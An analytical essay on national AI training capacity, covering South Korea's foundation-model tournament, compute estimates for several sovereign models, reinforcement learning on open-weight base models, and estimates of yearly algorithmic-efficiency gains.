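The South Korean government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to produce a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign lab. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the project as a tournament with rounds of about six months. Fifteen consortia applied, and five won places: SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. After each round the government drops the weakest and moves their resources to the remaining teams. The whole budget, which also pays for data and recruitment, is about $350 million.

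For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and distributed them to the other three teams. An even split would have given each team about 1,000, enough for 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at a third of peak speed.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI came last, and the government disqualified Naver for using vision and audio encoders from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could replace the Qwen ones at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the original rules were unclear, and the government decided only after the models were submitted that teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves.

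This is a strict test of where a model's parameters come from, but it doesn't cover the training text. Nvidia's public datasets supplied about 70 percent of Motif 3's pretraining text, and SK Telecom generated some of its training text with other developers' open models. A team can therefore pass the test and still depend on foreign companies to keep publishing datasets and models.

The government held an extra contest to fill the gap. The winner was Motif Technologies, a start-up that split off from the Korean software company Moreh in February 2025. In the first half of 2026, each of the four teams had about 768 Nvidia B200s, Blackwell chips that are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. All four teams released new models in July.

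The ministry in charge of science announced the second result on 18 August. Seoul Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, gives the marking scheme:

- 40 points for benchmarks, of which 25 came from nine hard tests in the Artificial Analysis index and 15 from a Korean government agency's own tests
- 35 points from ten experts, who looked at plans for industrial use
- 25 points from 49 professional users and 185 members of the public

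SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert evaluation and 5 in the user evaluation (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had shown "outstanding technological capabilities" but scored lower on usability. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is the largest of the four models, at 750 billion parameters.

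The tournament therefore eliminated Motif, the team with the highest score on the international index. That makes sense if the government mainly wants a model that Korean companies will use, since Motif was a small start-up competing with a telecoms company that could put its model into its own services. It makes less sense if the aim is to catch up with the leading labs. But if the government had picked a single champion in 2025, it would almost certainly have overlooked Motif, which wasn't among the first five teams.

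### A.X K1's compute, worked out two ways

SK Telecom's first-round model, A.X K1, is the best case for checking estimates of training compute, because the company published its plan, its token counts and its measured speed. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the plan as 1,024 H200s for about 75 days, with each chip sustaining 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10^14 × 75 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

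The engineers chose the model's size to fit this budget. When tests showed that the chips ran slower than the engineers had assumed, SK Telecom added another 512 chips several days into the run.

The token method gives a lower figure, about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for 10 trillion tokens. The model's three pretraining stages used 7 trillion, 1.66 trillion and 0.6 trillion tokens, a total of 9.26 trillion, for which the same method gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

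For the hardware method, the most useful figure is the speed that SK Telecom measured after tuning its software, 3.02 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Pretraining took about 73 days. If the extra chips arrived after a week, the calculation is:

(1,024 × 7 + 1,536 × 66) × 86,400 × 3.02 × 10^14 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figure is 40 to 55 percent higher than the token method gives. Lost time probably explains most of the gap. The measured speed comes from a test on 64 servers, whereas a real run also stops for faults, restarts and checkpoints. Interruptions reduced the training speed of the successor to Switzerland's Apertus by about 30 percent, and the same loss here would reduce the hardware figure to 2.0 × 10^24. Training on longer passages, as in the last stage, is also slower.

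The best estimate is therefore about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/250 of the compute used to train Grok 4. A.X K1's chips ran at a measured 31 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, or 15 percent of their 8-bit peak. This supports the usual assumption that training runs achieve about a third of peak performance, if the peak is the 16-bit figure.

The chips were much slower at first, at 0.95 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Most of the improvement came from changing how the engineers split the model among them. The engineers had spread each layer's experts over 32 chips, which put too much traffic on the network. Spreading them over 8 and making other layout changes nearly tripled the speed. Without this tuning, the same run would have taken more than seven months.

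A government grant helped to fund SK Telecom's A.X K1, but the state didn't supply the cluster. In the first round, the government rented chips for other teams, including some from SK Telecom. SK Telecom may have rented some of the chips it trained on, since its own account discusses network limits in "managed cloud environments" and gives Amazon's as an example.

The resulting model, A.X K1, was good but uneven when SK Telecom compared it with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored highest on a 2025 mathematics competition, with 89.8 against 88.4 and 86.0. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 36 against 53 and 54. SK Telecom claims a "distinctive advantage" in Korean, but A.X K1 came first in only one of the five Korean knowledge tests and tied for first in another.

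### What Motif 3's score of 47 means

Motif 3 used about half as much pretraining compute as A.X K1. It has 314 billion parameters but activates only 13.2 billion for each token, according to Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), and it trained on 12.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Motif used B200s. If it had all 768 of the government's chips and ran them as fast as SK Telecom ran the same type, pretraining would have taken about a month. That would fit between March 2026, the date of the newest training data, and the model's release in July.

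Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leader in August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63. The ministry compared these scores with January's, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best Korean model had 32, according to Newspim, a Korean news agency. The gap with the leader had shrunk from 19 points to 16.

Comparing dates is more informative than comparing points, because a point may be harder to gain at the top of the scale than in the middle. Motif 3 scored lower in August than GPT-5.2 had in January, so the best Korean model was at least seven months behind the leader on this index. The leader a year earlier, in August 2025, would presumably have scored somewhat below GPT-5.2, so Motif 3 probably comes close to matching it and may count as near-frontier. The other three Korean models are harder to place because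 the ministry said only that all four had scored at least 31.

An index like this scores many models on the same tests, so it is good for ranking them roughly but much worse for showing what a model can't do. The next table compares Motif 3 with five Chinese open-weight or commercial models that Motif chose, all larger or of undisclosed size.

| Test | Motif 3 | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
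| Customer service for a bank, using tools | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Tasks in a computer's command line | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Writing code for scientific research | 40.6 | 53.5 |
| Research-level physics problems | 6.6 | 12.9 |

Motif 3 does best at long tasks with software tools and ranks last of the six models on the science questions and the scientific code. Motif tested its own model and took the other scores from public leaderboards, so small differences mean little.

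Training aimed at particular skills can also raise a score without making a model more knowledgeable. Motif used reinforcement learning to teach a version of its model when to decline a question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a third of a point for not answering and nothing for a wrong answer. On a test of factual knowledge, Motif 3 then answered 30 percent of questions correctly and scored 72 out of 100 for avoiding made-up answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger Chinese model, got 43 percent right but scored only 6 for avoiding false answers. Which model is better depends on what the user needs, and a single average score does not show this difference.

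Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index in September 2026, so Motif 3's score of 47 can't be compared with later scores. The two leading models scored 53 on the new version.

### The runs side by side

Apertus is the largest of these runs by compute and the most fully documented. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The simple token formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is within 7 percent of that figure. Falcon 180B, an earlier example, came from a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, and its figures come from the model's public description. The estimates for Falcon and the Korean models use the token formula. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

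| Model | Date | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE | Sept 2023 | up to 4,096 A100 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | State research institute |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | Sept 2025 | 2,048–4,096 GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | Public universities and supercomputer |
| A.X K1, South Korea | Jan 2026 | 1,024–1,536 H200 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Grant; no state chips |
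| Solar Open 2, South Korea | July 2026 | – | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | Tournament |
| A.X K2, South Korea | July 2026 | 512 B200 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | Tournament |
| Motif 3, South Korea | July 2026 | B200, number unclear | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | Tournament |

Upstage took the starting values for about 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's parameters from its previous model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), so the training run was very nearly from scratch.

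The FLOP column covers only the final pretraining run, so it understates total compute. Apertus's main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating it on 4,096 chips would take about 90 days with overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The column also excludes post-training. Motif trained six specialist versions of its model with reinforcement learning and a seventh on examples, then combined their skills in one model. That work may account for much of its score.

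### Did more compute buy better models?

Among these models, age predicts quality better than training compute does. Falcon 180B took almost four times as much compute as Motif 3, but it predates the training methods that make current models good at reasoning and using tools, and it wouldn't be competitive today.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 and A.X K2 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they have the same developer and the same number of active parameters. A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens but beat A.X K1 "across the board", by more than 30 percentage points on some tests, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The company mainly credits better data. It had about 16 trillion tokens available, scored documents for educational value and difficulty, and saved the hardest material for the later stages of training. It also added much more text about programming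 and using tools.

The improvement can't all be credited to SK Telecom's choice of data. A.X K2 also has 256 experts instead of 192 and a new way of handling long texts. SK Telecom used stronger open models than before to write some of the training data, so the second model also benefited from six months of other developers' progress.

Motif's result also suggests that good engineering can get much more out of a small compute budget. Its model activates so few parameters that each token takes only two-fifths as much compute as SK Telecom's model needs, so Motif could train on 50% more tokens.

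Compute may still matter. The six runs differ in compute by a factor of about seven, which is too little for its effect to stand out against three years of better methods. SK Telecom left out about half of the data it had collected because it lacked the compute and time to use it all, and it expects that training on more would improve the model. It also attributes A.X K1's weaker results on long documents and coding to its smaller budget. The company has an interest in saying so because it wants more support, but the explanation is plausible. A better test would be to give one team ten times as many chips and keep the training recipe the same, which no government has done yet.

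Apertus's developers wanted a model whose data and code anyone can inspect. They left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where the opt-out came after the page was collected. They also gave about 40 percent of the pretraining text to languages other than English, with more than 1,800 languages in all. These choices reduced the model's performance somewhat on the usual tests, but they produced something that commercial labs don't offer, so Apertus shouldn't be judged by its rank on an index of English reasoning and coding tests.

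### From a thousand chips to a frontier-scale run

These models are strong evidence that a middle-sized country can train a useful model of its own at a modest price. Renting 1,000 B200s for six months costs about 40 billion won, somewhat under $30 million, according to an official quoted by Seoul Shinmun. A.X K2's pretraining used 512 of these chips for about 70 days, which would cost about 8 billion won at the same rate, excluding salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

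However, South Korea had advantages that few other countries share. Kan and colleagues point out that SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Most governments that back models start from someone else's open weights, and the Korean results are a poor guide to how they would do if they trained from scratch.

The same runs are much weaker evidence that frontier-scale capacity is spreading. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026. At a third of peak speed, 1,000 B200s would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a seventh of the frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25. Even if the government ended the tournament and gave all 3,000 chips to one team, that team could reach about 40 percent of the threshold in 100 days.

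The main obstacle to a run of that size is getting enough chips in one tightly coupled block, rather than money. A single run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 7,000 B200s for 100 days at a third of peak speed, or about 11,000 at the roughly one-fifth of peak that A.X K2's chips averaged. At the price the government now pays, the run would cost between 150 and 240 billion won, roughly a third to a half of the tournament's budget. If a leading lab has already completed an undisclosed run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold and the cost would both be six times higher, and the cost would exceed the present budget.

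The government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It still plans to choose two final teams early in 2027. But according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Ryu said in August that there was agreement on moving away from picking a few winners and redesigning the project so that Korean models could compete with the frontier companies. He promised details once the budget was settled. The ministry is also considering a separate programme for frontier-level models, and Lee reports that it may make the tournament part of that programme or change the tournament to fit it.

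South Korea could have enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The government's share of the country's planned 260,000 Blackwells is about 50,000, and a fifth of those would be enough if they arrive and the government puts them in one place. It would then have to decide which team gets them, and Motif, which did the most with the least compute, is no longer in the tournament.

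## Can reinforcement learning on an open model take the place of pretraining?

Reinforcement learning can make a free open-weight model much better at solving problems in a few days on a few hundred chips, but it depends on pretraining that someone else has done. DeepSeek used about a twentieth as many GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1 as on training its base model. A state can get a good model cheaply this way, but how close it comes to the leading models depends largely on the base model. The leading labs apply the same method to better base models with far more chips.

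### One step of the loop

A recent experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how the method works. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, started with an open-weight model of 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and 48,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each training step had five parts:

1. Pick 512 problems.
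2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each problem, of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Score each attempt, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Subtract the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the attempts with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

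The updated model then starts on the next 512 problems. This run had 200 steps, so the model saw each problem about twice. The training data was a collection of problems with known answers, so nobody had to write solutions.

The subtraction leaves every attempt at zero if all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better results when they left such problems out of the update.

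### Where the computing goes

A step in the Berkeley run could produce up to 134 million tokens, or 27 billion over the whole run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six:

8 × 14 billion × 27 billion ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a six-hundredth of the pretraining compute of South Korea's A.X K1.

By this count, the updates use three times as much arithmetic as generating the attempts, but generation usually takes most of the chips' time. A chip can process all of an attempt's tokens at once during an update, but it has to generate them one at a time and read the model's parameters from memory again for each, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time.

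Generation also puts far less strain on the network than pretraining does, because each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can generate attempts without contacting the other groups. Khatri and colleagues therefore assigned some chips to generating attempts and the rest to updating the model. Only the generated text and updated copies of the model have to travel between them. The text of 134 million tokens takes up about half a gigabyte, and a copy of a 14-billion-parameter model about 28 gigabytes. Even the slow links of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's TX-GAIN cluster could deliver that copy in under 20 seconds.

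The copies can also be slightly out of date. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the updating chips run up to eight steps ahead of the generating ones. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, which would be about a minute and a half per step on 500 chips. At that rate, a generating chip could work with parameters more than ten minutes old, whereas in ordinary pretraining every chip waits for the others every few seconds.

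The chips that update the model still need a fast network between them, and so do the chips that share a copy of a large model. But a government that bought modest clusters for inference could use much of that hardware for reinforcement learning too.

### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later disclosed its training cost in the journal *Nature*. The cost was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 Nvidia H800s.

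These figures don't quite match. The run would have taken about 41,000 GPU-hours, so $294,000 implies a rate of about $7 an hour, compared with a little over $2 an hour for V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. The $294,000 probably also covers R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's training at 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75 percent of V3's pretraining compute. Together, the two runs would cost about $300,000 for 141,000 hours at V3's hourly rate.

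| Stage | H800-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $6 million |
| R1-Zero | 100,000 | $215,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $88,000 |

The last two costs are estimates at V3's hourly rate.

Reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training the base model. Three of the EU's small "Fast Lane" awards, at 50,000 GPU-hours each, would cover it.

The real cost of training R1 was higher than the disclosed $294,000, which probably leaves out salaries and failed attempts. DeepSeek also experimented first with smaller models on older A100 chips. TechSpot reports doubts among industry experts about such low figures. Estimates for V3, the base model, range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If the higher estimates are right, V3 accounts for an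 even larger share of the total, and a state that downloads it saves even more.

### K2 Think, an Emirati example

The United Arab Emirates has tried this approach at the government-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning system built on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. At one byte per parameter, the model fits easily on a single modern accelerator.

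K2 Think's developers first trained the model on a public set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science and other subjects. In the finished system, outside models write a plan for each question and pick the best of K2 Think's three answers.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after each stage. The first two columns cover editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. The last column combines these with two harder sets, weighted by the number of questions.

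| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | All four maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 79.3 | 72.1 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| With outside planning and choice of three answers | 90.8 | 81.2 | 68.0 |

Reinforcement learning added six or seven points on the two competitions. It helped much more when the developers skipped the worked solutions and applied it directly to Alibaba's model, raising scores on the 2024 test by nearly 40 percent. But that version still ended well behind the one trained on the worked solutions.

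K2 Think's developers claim it has the best mathematics results of any open-source model, including rivals many times larger. The comparison is unfair because K2 Think had three attempts and outside help on each question, while the other models had one attempt and no help. Without the extra help, its combined score of 63.6 would put it behind three open models in the developers' own results: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B (67.2), a 32-billion-parameter Nvidia model (65.8) and DeepSeek V3.1 (64.4).

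The claim that K2 Think beats OpenAI's much smaller GPT-OSS 20B at coding is wrong. The text reports programming test scores of 64 for K2 Think and 42 for GPT-OSS 20B, but the developers' table of results lists 73 for GPT-OSS 20B.

K2 Think is still a respectable result for a university team, and a 32-billion-parameter model that comes close to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1 on hard mathematics is useful to a country with few chips. But the base model came from Alibaba, and the system runs on hardware from the American company Cerebras. That hardware generates about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual cloud speed, because it keeps the whole model in on-chip memory. The Emirati team's contribution was adapting the model, and the developers describe the project partly as practice for improving the foundation models they train themselves.

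### How far more reinforcement learning can go

If reinforcement learning kept improving a model at a steady rate, a state could make up for a weak base by running it for longer. The evidence so far points to diminishing returns. Over a limited range, scores follow a simple rule:

score ≈ starting score + gain per tenfold × log₁₀(compute / starting compute)

If the first tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds five points, the next tenfold adds another five, for ten times the price.

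Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted this rule to two runs, then continued both until they had used nearly twice as much compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the prediction, but the one trained on mathematics and code fell below it as its scores began to level off. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve that accounts for this leveling off, and it correctly predicted the second half of their 100,000 GPU-hour run.

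The base model affects both the initial performance and the maximum performance that reinforcement learning can reach. When Khatri and colleagues applied the same recipe to a larger mixture-of-experts model, it outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to test more systematically how pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them a reasoning format, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, comparing 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They also generally gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which widened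 their lead over models with weaker pretraining. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

These models are tiny by current standards, and chess has a clear right answer for every move. But if the pattern holds for large models, a state with a weaker base model can't expect to catch up by matching the leaders' reinforcement learning.

### Does it teach anything new?

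Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test compares how often a model solves a problem in a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should solve far more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but no more when both are given a thousand attempts.

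That is roughly what Cheng, Huang and colleagues found on most mathematics tests, where the trained models did better on single attempts but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on single attempts and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that it already preferred.

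Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results by asking what the base model can already do:

- If it sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning can make success more frequent.
- If it has all the necessary skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may fail because there are no successes to reward. A modest number of worked examples can get it started.
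- If it lacks some of the skills, it needs more training of other kinds first.

Qu's experiments on synthetic tasks with three small language models support the second point. Models that reliably performed each individual step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training.

In the Berkeley run, each problem came up about twice and got about 34 attempts in total. If the base model solved a problem once in a thousand tries, the run had only about a 3 percent chance of producing even one success to learn from, unless practice on other problems helped. Reinforcement learning can therefore replace some further pretraining of an already capable base model, but it can't supply knowledge that the base model never had.

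Training a model in one subject can also make it worse at others. After the same mathematics training, the Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family often had their scores on tests outside mathematics move in opposite directions. A ministry that trained a model on tax calculations would have to check that the model could still draft letters.

### The leaders use it too

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can replace pretraining comes from OpenAI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had until recently spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could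 reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

In Epoch AI's illustration, improved post-training lets a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Even with that saving, pretraining costs ten times as much as post-training.

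Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller base model because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data than OpenAI could manage before its competitors moved ahead.

The saving also looks like a one-off. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then raise total compute quickly. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this rate of growth probably couldn't last much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok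 4.

DeepSeek's 141,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a competitive run needs now. In Shen and colleagues' projections, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 percent as budgets grew. If the same share applied to a run the size of Grok 4's, the reinforcement learning alone would take between 1 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 600 to 800 times more than DeepSeek's two runs, which come to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at a third of peak performance. JUPITER, also running at a third of peak, would need five to seven months for reinforcement learning at Grok 4's scale. The projection extrapolates far beyond the chess models it is based on, which had at most 2 billion parameters, but it suggests that a state can't stay near the frontier with a few hundred chips.

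### Depending on whoever releases the base

A state that builds on open weights has to wait for a developer to publish them, but the wait is currently short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. The lag is longer for small models, but in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects open models that run on a personal computer to gain the abilities of leading models in less than a year.

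The overall lag between open and closed models can hide large gaps in particular skills. When British and American government testers published their results in July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model they had assessed for cyber ability. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for the previous best open model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But it never gained full control of the software, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed the simulated corporate attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The browser score comes from a single benchmark, so its margin of error is wide.

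Adapting Kimi K3 also takes a lot of hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 H200s, with no room left for computation. A cluster of 512 H200s, somewhat like the one DeepSeek used for R1, could hold at most 25 copies of the model to generate attempts, even with no chips set aside to update it. The best open base models may therefore be too large for the clusters that smaller states are buying, although a state could start from a smaller model, as the UAE did.

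The licence also limits who can sell access to Kimi K3. According to Kan and colleagues, any business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer it. A ministry that runs the model for its own staff would presumably be exempt, but a national cloud company that sells it to hospitals and banks might not be.

Releases could also stop. A developer may decide that it can earn more by keeping its best model private, or its government may forbid publication. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict future models, for instance if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A state would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated. Kan and colleagues illustrate this with an organisation in 2028 that has to keep its data in-house and is stuck with a model from 2027. Reinforcement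 learning could delay the problem, but each tenfold increase in compute would improve the model only about as much as the one before.

Chinese and American companies are no longer the only suppliers of open models, though. All four South Korean teams in the July round published their models, and Switzerland's Apertus is open too. These models are weaker than the best Chinese ones, but they give other countries a fallback. Each government that pays for pretraining and publishes the result makes the others a little less dependent on China and the United States.

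### Training capacity or the ability to adapt?

Reinforcement learning on open models mainly spreads the ability to adapt them. R1's two runs used about a 300th of the current frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and they would have been useless without V3. A state that repeated them would learn to run a medium-sized cluster, write automatic graders and test a model, but not to collect trillions of tokens or keep thousands of chips synchronized for months.

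Reinforcement learning on an open model could still produce a near-frontier model, meaning one that matches the leading models of a year earlier, no matter who did the pretraining. Good open base models are only months behind the frontier, so the additional work might be small. A near-frontier model may be all that many governments need, especially for tasks with checkable answers such as coding or engineering calculations.

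Large national machines such as JUPITER, or the scattered blocks of India's chip pool, could support reinforcement learning at a scale close to a leading lab's run in 2025, because reinforcement learning is easier to split up than pretraining. A state that did this on its own base model, even a modest one, would gain real training capacity, while a state that used someone else's would have a better version of that model until the next release.

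## How soon do efficiency gains bring past frontier capability within reach?

A state with a tenth of a leading lab's training compute could probably match that lab's current model in one to two years, provided its team knows the newest methods by then. The wait is uncertain because estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The leading labs apply the same improvements to far more chips, so they would have a better model by the time the state matched today's.

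### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train last year and an equally capable one takes 2 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has risen fivefold. The name is slightly misleading because better training data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

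New models are usually trained with both better methods and more compute than old ones, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their capabilities. The ideal experiment would train a very large model with the methods of several years ago, but nobody spends that much money on outdated methods, so researchers have to work from existing models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how accurately models predict the next word of a text. They fitted an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and its amount of training text, and that allows both to become more productive each year. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every eight months:

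2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The 95 percent interval for the time it takes efficiency to double is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which equals a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is best read as a description of past progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer models by combining 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that:

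capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared small and large models from the same generation of Meta's Llama family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

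The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Two of the Llama generations give annual savings of 4x and 5x, but the third gives 20x. With the statistical margins included, the range is 1x to 50x.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its method is also the simplest: for each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. For a score of 20, slightly below GPT-4's, the compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. The median across all the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave 57, which MIRI rounds to 60.

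The slopes of the lines for individual scores range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000 times a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, and methods can't have improved that much in a week.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on a few such models. MIRI reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another large model. The weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, but he agrees that 3 times a year is too low.

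### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures catch-up, the rate at which compute requirements fall for a capability that some model already has. The *Rosetta Stone* paper instead tries to isolate how much improved methods help developers at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model.

Developers can learn from a leader through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with only 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3 percent doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis excluded distilled models, whereas MIRI included them. MIRI's choice suits a state trying to catch up, because it can use whatever models are available.

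Anson Ho, who led both earlier studies, wrote the Epoch AI review. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he says the evidence looks "pretty shoddy". Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates still differed by a factor of ten in October 2026.

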